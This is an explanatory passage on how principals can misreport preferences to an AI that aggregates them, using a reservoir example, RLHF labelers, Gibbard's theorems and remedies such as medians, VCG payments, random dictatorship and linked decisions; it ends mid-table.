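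Suppose three countries share a reservoir and have to set its level on a scale from 0 to 100. Country L wants 20, country M wants 40, and country H wants 90. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wants. An AI that maximizes the equally weighted sum of utilities asks each country for its preferred level and sets the reservoir to the average, 50, because that minimizes the total loss.

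If L reports 0 instead of 20, the average falls to 43.3 and L's loss falls from 900 to 544. M and H then have reason to change their reports too. The reports settle when L reports 0, M reports 20 and H reports 100, which puts the level at 40. L and H are then at the ends of the scale and M has the level it wants, so no country can gain by changing its report.

| Reports from L, M and H | Level | Loss for L | Loss for M | Loss for H | Total loss |
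|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 90 (all honest) | 50 | 900 | 100 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 0, 40, 90 (only L lies) | 43.3 | 544 | 11 | 2,178 | 2,733 |
| 0, 20, 100 (all strategic) | 40 | 400 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,900 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a standard measure of this damage, the price of anarchy. For losses, it is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Here it is 2,900/2,600, or about 1.12.

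Misreporting also hides information from the AI. If H wanted a level of 45 instead of 90, the strategic reports would be the same and the AI would still choose 40, although the best level would now be 35. The average is meant to reflect how far apart the countries' preferred levels are, but the AI learns from strategic reports only whether L and H want more water or less.

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives a general formula for an odd number of participants. With three countries, the strategic level is the median of their preferred levels and two fixed points, 33.3 and 66.7. These points are the averages when one or two countries report 100 and the rest report 0. Here, the strategic level is the median of 20, 33.3, 40, 66.7 and 90, which is 40. If the scale had no ends, the reports would never settle, because L and H could always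 exaggerate further.

The owners of the dam can exaggerate too, even if the AI requires each country's utilities to run from 0 to 10. Suppose North's weight is 0.55. If both countries report honestly, plan A scores 5.5, plan B scores 4.5 and plan C scores 6, so the AI chooses C. If North claims that C is worth 0 to it, C's score falls to 2.7 and the AI chooses A. South cannot prevent this, because a plan that North rates at 0 cannot score more than 4.5. A country with slightly more than half the weight can therefore get its favourite plan every time. At equal weights, the lie only ties A with B. A coin toss between them is worth 5 to North, less than the 6 it gets from C by being honest.

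If the AI follows Critch's recursion, a country can also gain by lying about its forecasts. In the sensor example, South believes a wet signal has probability 0.3. If South reports 0.7, the AI shifts less weight to North after a wet signal and chooses plan C rather than A. After a dry signal, the AI still chooses B. South's expected utility rises from 7 to 8.8 under its true forecast, while North's falls from 9 to 5.4 under North's forecast.

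### Lying by demonstration

An AI that learns from behaviour instead of reports has the same weakness. In a multi-principal assistance game, a human can act as if they had different preferences.

Fickinger and colleagues work out the best lie against a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI describes each demonstration τ by a list of feature counts φ(τ), such as the number of days on which the operator stored water. It assumes that the reward is ω · φ(τ) for some list of weights ω, and that people choose τ with probability e^(ω · φ(τ))/Z(ω), where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of the probability of all N demonstrations is then

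ω · (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) − N log Z(ω)

The AI picks the ω that maximizes this expression. The derivative of log Z(ω) is the average feature count that the model predicts, written E[φ]. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

E[φ] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

The fitted model therefore reproduces the average of the demonstrations, just as the reservoir AI averages the reports. Suppose demonstrator i wants the AI's behaviour to have the feature counts φ*. Solving for that person's own demonstration gives

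φ(τᵢ) = Nφ* − (the sum of everyone else's feature counts)

If no possible demonstration has these counts, the demonstrator chooses the closest one. For country L, the formula gives 3 × 20 − 40 − 90 = −70, and the closest report on the scale is 0.

Finding the right sequence of actions is harder than naming a number, but a computer can do it quickly. A solver minimizes a squared distance over the demonstrator's occupancy measures (the expected counts of each action in each state), in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Fickinger and colleagues show that computational difficulty gives no protection against lying here, although some researchers had hoped it would, as it does for some voting rules. The solver matches features and does not maximize the liar's reward directly, so it finds a good lie but not necessarily the best one.

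In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues tested the solver on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. Two humans each gave one demonstration of up to 40 steps. The AI pooled the demonstrations, fitted a single reward to them and sent a robot along the best route for that reward. Human 2 valued the three features at 0.9, 1 and 0.

When human 1 cared only about the first feature, human 2 did best by being honest. When human 1 cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to human 2, the solver found that human 2 should give a false demonstration. The calculation included the reward human 2 received during the demonstration itself. The false demonstration changed both the reward the AI inferred and the route the robot took. In the December version of the experiment, the robot's route produced much less total welfare when human 2 lied than when human 2 had a reason to be honest. These small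 tests show that a person can gain by lying, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Fickinger and colleagues also give the real example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations with users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages. These messages worked much like an exaggerated demonstration, since they changed the chatbot's behaviour more than ordinary messages would have.

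### Gibbard's theorems

Two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard show that a better method of inference cannot solve the problem in general. They concern which rules for turning several people's choices into one outcome give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues call a rule that does this "straightforward", though the usual term is "strategyproof".

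The 1973 theorem covers rules that do not use chance. If such a rule can produce three or more outcomes and people may have any preferences over them, it is strategyproof only if one person is a dictator, who can always choose the outcome. A rule with only two possible outcomes can be strategyproof without a dictator. In a majority vote between plans A and B, for example, nobody gains by voting for the plan they like less.

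The 1978 theorem covers rules that use chance. Every such rule that is strategyproof is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets a single person pick from a fixed menu of lotteries or has only two possible outcomes.

To apply the theorems to assistance games, Fickinger and colleagues treat each demonstration as a vote and the AI's later behaviour as the outcome. Several conditions have to hold:

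- The demonstrations themselves matter little to the humans compared with what the AI does afterwards.
- The humans may have any preferences over the AI's behaviour.
- The AI cannot pay or charge the humans to influence what they demonstrate.
- For the 1978 theorem, each demonstration must be the best choice for a whole range of similar utilities, and not only for one exact set of numbers.

The reservoir example does not meet the second condition, because each country has one preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Countries can still manipulate the average, but the theorems do not rule out a strategyproof rule in this case, such as one based on the median.

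The simplest strategyproof rule that gives everyone a chance is random dictatorship, in which the AI picks one principal by lot and does what that principal wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a strategyproof way to combine preferences. In the reservoir example, random dictatorship has an expected total loss of 5,200, which is twice the loss under honest averaging and far above the 2,900 lost when everyone manipulates the average. A strategyproof rule can therefore produce larger losses than a rule that people manipulate.

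### Labelers who lie

Labelers can also misreport their preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where their choices between answers train a language model's reward model. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that when labelers' values conflict, this is partly a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests.

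Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices amounts to a Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that this can give labelers a reason to misreport. In the earlier example, three people ranked the answers P-Q-R and two ranked them Q-R-P. Q won with a score of 0.7, against 0.6 for P. If the three P supporters pretend that Q is their last choice, Q's score falls to 0.4 and P wins. The two Q supporters can respond by pretending that R is their favourite. R then wins with a score of 0.7, although all five people prefer Q to R. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice doesn't make the method strategyproof either.

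Fitting a separate reward to each labeler also lets labelers gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers, whom we can call Iris and Omar. Iris values only detail, and Omar values only politeness. Answer a has ½ unit of each quality, while answer b has ¾ unit of detail and no politeness. The AI chooses the answer with the higher total.

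| Weights that Iris reports | Total for a | Total for b | Choice | True utility for Iris | True utility for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on detail, 0 on politeness | 1 | ¾ | a | ½ | ½ |
| 1 on detail, −1 on politeness | ½ | ¾ | b | ¾ | 0 |

Iris can convey these weights just by comparing answers as someone who disliked politeness would. Omar loses more from her lie than she gains, so the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

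The same lie works under max-min training. Suppose Omar instead puts a weight of ½ on each quality. Answer a is then worth ½ to both labelers, and answer b is worth ¾ to Iris and ⅜ to Omar. With honest reports, the AI chooses a, because the worst-off labeler gets ½ instead of ⅜. If Iris pretends to dislike politeness, a appears to be worth 0 to her, so the AI chooses b and she gets ¾ instead of ½.

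### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest labeler can destroy almost all of the value of a method that maximizes the sum of the labelers' utilities. In a version with eleven labelers, ten get a utility of 1 each from answer a and 0 from answer b, while the eleventh gets 0 from a and 0.01 from b. Answer b is also written in rhyme, which nobody cares about. The eleventh labeler pretends to love rhyme so much that b appears to give that labeler a utility of slightly more than 10. The AI therefore chooses b, and the true total falls from 10 to 0.01.

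This lie works only if the AI accepts that one labeler's feelings are ten times as strong as anyone else's. If everyone's utilities had to run from 0 to 1, b could score at most 1 and the lie would fail.

The paper's other main result is that with k labelers, every strategyproof method, however much data it has, will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total. The proof turns the learning problem into a vote and applies Gibbard's theorems, which show that the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships, rules with two possible outcomes, and lotteries over such rules.

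Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others. All ten have the same second choice, which is worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but any dictator, even one drawn by lot, picks their own favourite, which is worth about 1 in total. A rule with only two possible outcomes does no better if many answers could have been the shared second choice, because its two outcomes are fixed before the labelers report their preferences.

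This is a worst case, and the loss from requiring strategyproofness is often much smaller. At the dam, random dictatorship gives the countries a total of 10, while plan C would give them 12. The loss is largest when a compromise is nobody's favourite but is almost as good for everyone as their favourite.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) considers full strategyproofness too restrictive and aims only to limit how much a group can gain by lying. In its model, each group cares only about how often the AI gives the group's favourite answer. A group then gains nothing by lying about its favourite, but may still gain by lying about how it ranks the other answers.

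### Do people misreport?

Laboratory experiments show that many people exaggerate when a group takes the average of their reports. Louis and colleagues had 135 students choose a number from 1 to 100 in groups of five, over about 80 rounds. Each student had a target and earned more the closer the group's number was to it. Students knew one another's targets and could watch the votes change before time ran out. In groups that used the plain average, the result was on average 4.6 points from the prediction for strategic voting and 8.5 points from the result honest votes would have given. Most votes were at an extreme of the scale.

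Other groups dropped the highest and the lowest vote before averaging, as some sports do with judges' scores. This rule, which is meant to discourage exaggeration, had little effect. Votes were on average 19.5 points from the voter's target, compared with 20.3 under the plain average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dropping one extreme vote on each side does not help much when several people on each side exaggerate.

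*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar game with 168 students in groups of 21, on a scale from 0 to 20. When students knew how the group's positions were distributed, 44.4% of votes were at the extreme that theory predicts, and only 8.9% matched the voter's own position. These figures exclude voters at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic votes are the same. Exaggeration was most common among students near the ends of the scale (58%) and least common among those near the middle (23%). Students exaggerated more as they gained experience and saw the results of earlier rounds.

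People exaggerate less when the best lie is harder to find. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems*, had groups divide a budget among several projects by averaging their proposals. Participants voted as theory predicts when the best strategy was easy to identify. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, studied votes on how much of a public good to provide. They found less exaggeration, and outcomes fell between those predicted for honest and for strategic voting.

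People also seem to adapt their behaviour to algorithms that learn from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. The songs came in random order, so only the instructions differed. People who believed that the algorithm gave most weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 times for people who believed that it gave most weight to listening time. Those who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who did not.

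In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so they wouldn't get too many similar ones, and one gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear more punk. The 47% is a rough estimate because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between runs.

The study is weaker evidence about misreporting among several principals, because each listener was trying to improve only their own recommendations. Many were helping the algorithm to understand them, like the person who makes one paperclip and one staple to teach an AI. But the study shows that ordinary users form a theory of how an algorithm learns and change their behaviour accordingly, as a principal must do to gain by misreporting.

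### What limits manipulation

Lying can be risky for a principal that doesn't know the weights or what others will report. Suppose North claims that plan C is worth nothing, believing that its own weight is 0.55 when it is really 0.45. Plan C then scores 3.3, plan A 4.5 and plan B 5.5, so plan B wins and North gets nothing instead of the 6 it would have got by reporting honestly. In the Borda example, P's supporters also need to know that Q is the main rival, and if other voters lie in response, they can end up with R, their last choice.

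Under an averaging rule, however, a principal needs very little information to gain by lying. Country L does best by reporting 0 whenever the other two reports add up to at least 60, so it does not need to know either of them exactly. De Sinopoli and colleagues also ran their game without telling students how the group's positions were distributed, and the share of strategic votes did not differ significantly from when students were told.

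Each lie has less effect when there are more principals. L's false report moves the reservoir by 6.7 points when there are three countries, but would move it by only 0.02 points with a thousand. A labeler who is one of thousands may not think lying is worth the trouble. Exaggerations in opposite directions can also cancel out. In De Sinopoli and colleagues' game with evenly spread positions, the average is 10 whether everyone is honest or everyone votes strategically.

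Having many participants does not protect the result if many of them lie and opinion is lopsided. Suppose 600 people want a reservoir level of 40 and 400 want 90. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 60. If everyone exaggerates, the 600 report 0, the 400 report 100, and the average is 40, which is what the larger group wants.

A few well-informed states face fewer of these limits. Each has a large share of the total weight, so one state's lie can change the outcome. The states know the rule and the weights because they negotiate them, whereas a labeler may not know how the developers will combine the answers. They can study one another's past policies and dam operations, and employ analysts to compute the best false demonstration. They are in a similar position to the students in Louis and colleagues' experiment, who played in small groups, knew everyone's targets and saw the votes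 as they changed. States that know one another this well can also recognize a crude exaggeration, but this helps only if their agreement lets the AI disregard a report that the other states dispute.

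## Ways to make honest reporting worthwhile

Gibbard's theorems apply when the principals give up almost nothing by demonstrating, they may have any preferences, and no money changes hands. A designer who can change one of these conditions may get honest reports without making anyone a dictator. Otherwise, the designer can accept a lottery or limit what each principal may claim over many decisions.

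### Demonstrations with consequences

An operator who shows the AI how to run a real dam also affects real water, so a misleading demonstration hurts the operator's own country while it lasts. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if the principals earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. In their December 2020 paper, each principal chooses the demonstration that maximizes

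β · (reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from the AI's later behaviour)

Here β measures how much the demonstration matters to the principal compared with everything the AI does afterwards.

Suppose each demonstration is a single action and all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M. A principal who demonstrates anything but a favourite action loses at least 1 unit of reward, which counts as a loss of at least β. The lie can improve the AI's response by at most M for that principal. If β is greater than M, lying never benefits the principal, however the AI turns demonstrations into behaviour.

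If rewards are not whole numbers, the smallest possible loss from a false demonstration is the gap between the best reward and the next best. The bound on β is then M divided by this gap. For example, North values the three plans at 10, 6 and 0. It loses at least 4β and gains at most 10 from a false demonstration, so it will be honest if β is above 10/4 = 2.5.

Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for a single step but state the result for runs of any length. With that definition, the result does not hold for longer runs. Suppose the operator and the AI each run the dam for ten seasons, rewards go from 0 to 6, and β is 7. A lie that gives up 1 unit in one season incurs a penalty of 7, but it could raise the AI's later total from 0 to 60. The argument works again if M is the largest total over the whole run (60 here) and the gap compares whole demonstrations. Even then,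 a principal with two equally good favourites can choose between them strategically, since neither choice incurs a penalty.

Smaller values of β make lying less common but don't rule it out. Fickinger and colleagues show this with three voters and three options, where the option with the most votes wins and ties are broken at random. A voter's utilities, from highest to lowest, are u₁, u₂ and u₃, and they add up to 1. Lying can help only if the other two voters split between this voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 on average. Voting for the second choice instead makes it win, which is worth u₂.

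- If β is 0, lying can pay when u₂ is above 1/3.
- If β is 1, the voter also receives the utility of the option they vote for. Honesty is worth u₁ + 1/3 and the lie is worth 2u₂, so lying can pay only when 2u₂ is above u₁ + 1/3.

A voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in the first case (0.4 against 0.33) but not in the second (0.8 against 0.83). The possible utilities form a triangle, and lying can benefit the voter in 1/3 of its area in the first case and 1/9 in the second. Fickinger and colleagues gave the difference as 1/9 in their July 2020 paper, but these figures differ by 2/9. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(6β + 3) for any β, which is 1/63 when β is 10 and never reaches zero.

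Fickinger and colleagues also added the penalty for lying to their grid experiment. Once β exceeded about 100, the strategic demonstrator became honest and total welfare rose sharply. This threshold is not comparable with the bounds above, because the solver weighs the demonstrator's reward against a squared distance between feature counts, not against the reward from the AI's behaviour. They think the chatbot Tay would not have learned to post racist messages if it had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender.

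For states, the main obstacle is time. If the AI will run the dam for 20 years and future years count as much as present ones, a β of 2.5 means that each country must first run the dam for 50 years. During those years, each operator follows its own favourite plan, which is worth a total of 10 a year instead of 12. Honest demonstrations also show only each country's favourite plan, so the AI still does not learn how good plan C is. Operating records from before anyone planned to build the AI would be a quicker source of evidence, since neither country had a reason to distort them to influence the AI.

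### Taking the median

Another approach, which works when each principal has a single preferred level, is to use the median of the reports. In the reservoir example, the reports are 20, 40 and 90, so the AI sets the level to 40. Country L wants less water, but lowering its report to 0 leaves the median at 40, and a report above 40 could only raise it. Likewise, country H can't raise the level by changing its report, and country M already has what it wants. No country can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

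The total loss is 2,900, the same as when all three countries manipulated the average. Under the median rule, the AI learns that H wants 90, but it cannot act on how far 90 is from 40. If that distance affected the level, H would again have a reason to exaggerate it.

With only two countries, neither report is in the middle, so the designer has to add a fixed number. If the reports are 20 and 90 and the fixed number is 50, the level is 50, the middle of the three. The rule remains strategyproof, but the countries have to negotiate the fixed number, which becomes the level whenever it lies between their reports.

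A policy usually has many features, and applying the median to each one separately can bring manipulation back. Take the two answers that Iris and Omar compared earlier. Answer a has ½ unit of detail and ½ unit of politeness, and answer b has ¾ unit of detail and no politeness. Suppose three labelers now report how much they value each quality:

| Labeler | Weight on detail | Weight on politeness | Value of a | Value of b |
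|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Third labeler | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.375 |

With the median weights of 0.5 and 0.4, option a scores 0.45 and option b scores 0.375, so the AI chooses a. If Iris falsely claims a politeness weight of 0.2, a's score falls to 0.35 and the AI chooses b, which she prefers. The true total falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Her lie works because the AI can get more detail only by giving up politeness.

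Kleine Buening and colleagues assume there are no such trade-offs and then build a median rule for RLHF, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.

1. For each labeler, the algorithm finds the MLE of that person's weights on a list of known features.
2. It draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the labeler reported. The region shrinks as the labeler makes more comparisons.
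3. It considers every way of picking one point from each region and takes the median of each weight separately. This produces a set of possible medians.
4. It gives each policy the lowest score that any of these medians would assign, and chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. This is the pessimistic part, which protects against policies that look good only because the data about them are thin.

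The method requires each person's reward to be a weighted sum of the features. It also requires the average feature values that policies can achieve to form a box, so that the AI can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler then gains no more from lying than a constant times

κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of labelers and n the number of comparisons each one makes. The factor κ is large if the comparisons say little about some of the policies that the AI might adopt. It covers all policies, not only the best one, because a lie could push the AI towards any of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

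If the labelers are honest, the average welfare lost has a similar bound with two parts. The first comes from using a median when the goal is defined by an average, and is proportional to √(d log(k/δ)/k). The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to k · √((d + log(k/δ))/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Adding labelers reduces the first part but increases the second, unless each labeler also makes more comparisons.

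The first part shrinks only if the median and the average converge as the population grows. Suppose 60% of labelers put a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% put −10 on it. The average is −3.4, but the median stays at 1 however many labelers there are. Like the sign estimator, the algorithm can therefore fail to account for how much a minority stands to lose.

With two or three states, the first part of the bound stays large regardless of the data. The dam also violates the box assumption, because water released for irrigation can't be used later to generate electricity. A plain median suits states better when they must agree on a single number, such as a reservoir level.

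The median of a set of yes-or-no votes is the majority's choice, which suggests that an AI system answering many separate questions could use a related rule and decide each one by majority vote. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that this rule is strategyproof if every question has two possible answers and people's utilities add up across questions. The rule ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority with weak preferences always outvotes a minority with strong ones.

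### Charging for influence

If the AI can charge its principals, it can use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which makes each principal pay for the harm its wishes cause the others. Suppose one unit of utility is worth $1 million to each government. If both report honestly, the AI chooses plan C, which has a total utility of 12. Without North, it would have chosen plan B, which is worth 10 to South. Plan C is worth only 6 to South, so North pays $4 million. South pays $4 million for the same reason, and each country has a net gain of $2 million.

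If North claims that plan C is worth nothing to it, A and B tie. If the AI picks A, North gets 10 million but pays 10 million, because South loses everything it would have had without North. If the AI picks B, North gets nothing and pays nothing. Either way, the lie reduces North's net gain from 2 million to zero.

In general, if the AI chooses plan x, North's net gain is

N(x) − (10 − S(x)) = N(x) + S(x) − 10

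where S(x) is the value that South reports. North cannot influence the 10, so it does best when the AI maximizes the sum of North's true value and South's report. The AI does this if North tells the truth.

The drawback is that the two countries lose 8 of the 12 million to charges and keep only 4 million in total, while a coin toss between A and B without charges would be worth 10 million to them. But returning the money can make lying worthwhile again. If North receives South's payment, for example, it can claim that plan A is worth 11.9 million. The AI still chooses C, but South's charge rises from 4 million to 5.9 million, and North receives the extra 1.9 million. The expected externality mechanism can return all the money by charging for expected harm, but honesty is then best only if the others are honest too and everyone knows how likely each possible preference is.

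*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG charges to groups that share one language model, such as departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider trains the language model on the usual penalized sum of rewards, weighted by group size. Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for example by giving its least favourite answer an even lower score. With the charges, honest reporting is each group's best choice whatever the other groups report, and no honest group ends up with negative net utility.

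To calculate a group's charge, the provider must know what the model would have been like without that group. With n groups, this takes n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the provider owing money to a group.

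The researchers tested the charges on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In the first task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the text. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its rewards differed from the other group's. Both lies produced a model the lying group liked better, but its charge rose by more than it gained. To save computation, the researchers selected from a set of blended models instead of retraining for every report.

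The method works only for sums. Sun and colleagues point out that it does not extend to max-min or the Nash rule, because neither splits into a separate term for each group. They also prove that, under the usual training penalties, no scheme can charge less than theirs if it makes honesty the best choice and never pays money out. A provider therefore cannot avoid the surplus by switching to another scheme of this kind.

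VCG also requires finding the exact best outcome, which training a language model rarely does. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this problem by solving a smaller one exactly. Its auction, MOSAIC, lets advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. It generates a list of candidate replies and picks one at random, with higher probabilities for replies that the advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to give. The payments are matched to this rule so that, for any list of candidates, honest reporting maximizes an advertiser's expected net gain. In tests with two advertisers and 50 user questions, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the theoretical optimum.

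Soumalias and colleagues cannot guarantee that every advertiser gains by taking part. In an ordinary auction, someone who doesn't bid neither gains nor loses, but a chatbot's reply can hurt an advertiser who did not bid. The dam has the same problem, because plan A would affect South even if South took no part in the decision.

Charges are also based on willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. Suppose South is poorer, so that a million dollars is worth three times as much to it as to North. In money, South then values B at 3.3 million and C at 2 million. Plan A wins with a total of 10 million, against 8 million for C. North pays 3.3 million, and South gets no water. Allies can also cheat together. If two countries each claim that their shared favourite is worth 100 million, removing either one alone would not change the choice, so neither pays anything.

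Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. Governments do compensate one another under treaties, so payments are more realistic between states than between volunteers who rate chatbot answers. The states would still need to find a third party to take the surplus, and they would need to agree on how to adjust for wealth.

Payments can also reward careful work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older peer prediction schemes, which pay for honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a mechanism that runs over many rounds and gives honest workers more influence or money in the long term. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, by Hao and Duan, that gives more weight to the labelers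 who prove most accurate. Weighting by accuracy makes sense if the labelers are estimating the same thing, but North and South disagree because each wants the water, not because either is inaccurate.

### Drawing lots and collecting rankings

Random dictatorship needs neither money nor restrictions on preferences. North's report decides the outcome if the AI draws North and has no effect otherwise, so North should report its true favourite. The states can choose any probabilities for the draw, as long as these do not depend on the reports.

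Random dictatorship picks one of k principals with equal probability and does what that principal most prefers. If no utility is negative, this achieves on average at least 1/k of the highest possible total utility, because each principal has a 1/k chance of getting its favorite outcome, which is worth at least as much to it as any compromise. No strategyproof method can guarantee more than about 1/k, so random dictatorship does about as well as any of them in the worst case.

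*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a harsher conclusion because it allows negative utilities, measured relative to a random choice between two answers. Suppose nine people each gain 1 from a "yes" and lose 1 from a "no", while a tenth loses 100 from a "yes" and gains 100 from a "no". Always answering "no" gives a total utility of 91. A random dictator says "yes" nine times out of ten, for an expected total of about −73. The loss in such cases has no limit. The paper found no conflict this extreme in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

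The paper also shows that, if utilities are linear in known features, a developer can train a single model that answers at random instead of training one model per person and drawing one by lottery. With the right probabilities, the single model can give everyone the same expected utility as the lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

Ordinary pooled training can produce such a model by accident. Suppose the labelers never make mistakes, all of them are equally likely to judge any given question, and the model later faces the same mix of two-answer questions as in training. On average, the trained model then has the same effect on people as letting a randomly drawn labeler answer each question, so labelers gain nothing by lying. In the earlier Borda example, a labeler could gain by lying because the AI always gave the answer with the highest fitted reward.

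Random dictatorship ignores everything except favourites. Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that collects full rankings, for cases with a short list of actions:

1. In each round, every principal in turn picks an action. The AI carries it out only if that principal has not picked it before.
2. An action earns 1 point when a principal picks it in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third, and so on.
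3. After each round, there is a small chance that the AI stops and chooses an action completely at random. The AI has a 50% chance of getting through all the rounds.
4. If it does, it chooses an action with probability proportional to the points.

Principals who care more about early rewards than late ones will pick their favourites first. The points give them the same incentive, because each principal has a fixed set of points to hand out and every point adds equally to an action's chances, so the largest share should go to the favourite. Step 4 is in effect a softer random dictatorship, equivalent to drawing a principal by lot and then drawing an action from that principal's ranking, with higher-ranked actions more likely.

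For the dam, plans A and B each get 1⅓ points and plan C gets 1. Including the chance of stopping early, the expected total is about 10.6, compared with 10 for random dictatorship and 12 for plan C. The published procedure has a small loophole, because North can pick A again in the third round instead of B. North loses nothing by doing this, since B is worth 0 to it, and B gets a third of a point less. The designer can close the loophole by accepting only new picks.

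A mechanism's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total utility to the mechanism's expected total. For m actions, Fickinger and colleagues prove that the distortion grows no faster than √(m log m). Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 1.8 for three actions and 21 for a hundred. The bound does not get worse as principals are added, which makes the mechanism attractive for large groups. Two countries are usually better off with random dictatorship, whose distortion is at most 2 if no utility is negative. Collecting their rankings would also be burdensome, because each country has to try out every plan, which takes six trial periods for three plans.

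### Limiting strong claims over many decisions

The remedies that use medians and lotteries keep reports honest by ignoring how much the principals care. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows how to use this information without charging money. If the same principals face many similar decisions, the designer can limit how often each one can claim to care strongly.

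Suppose North and South disagree about the water level in both spring and summer. Each country values getting its way at 2 in the season it cares about more and at 1 in the other. The AI sides with whichever country claims to care more and tosses a coin if the claims are equal. If the AI treats the seasons separately, both countries always claim 2, so every decision is a coin toss and each country expects 1.5 in total.

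Now let each country make only one strong claim. Suppose North cares more about spring. The table shows what North can expect:

| Where South makes its strong claim | North claims spring (honest) | North claims summer (a lie) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1.5 | 1 |
| Summer | 2 | 1.5 |

North does better by reporting honestly in both cases. If South cares more about summer, each country gets its way in the season that matters most to it, and the total rises from 3 to 4.

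Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version for any number of principals. Each principal must report every level of preference as often as it is expected to occur. If a country is expected to care strongly about half of the decisions, it must report a strong preference on exactly half. The AI then applies its usual rule as if all the reports were true.

This forces small lies, because the real numbers vary by chance. Such a country will have to misstate its feelings about 4 times on average over 100 decisions (4%), and about 8 times over 400 decisions (2%). The share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√K for K decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later corrected a definition in the paper. It shows that the theorem holds once a bound on the number of lies is loosened, and that the share of lies still approaches zero as the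 number of decisions grows.

The theorem requires a rule that is Pareto optimal in expectation, and maximizing a sum with positive weights satisfies this. If a country could gain by swapping its strong and weak claims, the rule would be letting it win the wrong decisions, and could be changed to help that country without hurting the others. With enough decisions, a country that reports as honestly as its budget allows gets almost what it would get if everyone were honest, whatever the others do. Groups of countries that conspire also gain almost nothing. With three or more principals, this requires the AI to check the reports for suspicious patterns and replace suspicious reports with random ones.

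Running a dam involves many repeated decisions, so this remedy suits countries better than most. It can't help with a one-time decision, such as where to build the dam. The countries must also know in advance how often each will care strongly, and one decision must not affect how much they care about the next. Multi-year droughts break this second condition. A country could use up its strong claims in the first dry year and have none left for the second. The remedy also works less well when a country cares little about later years, because it then has less reason to save its claims.

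The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | When honesty is the best choice | Main cost | Use by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly demonstrations | If the demonstration matters enough compared with the AI's later behaviour | Long demonstrations that reveal only favourites | Past operating records are more practical than new demonstrations |
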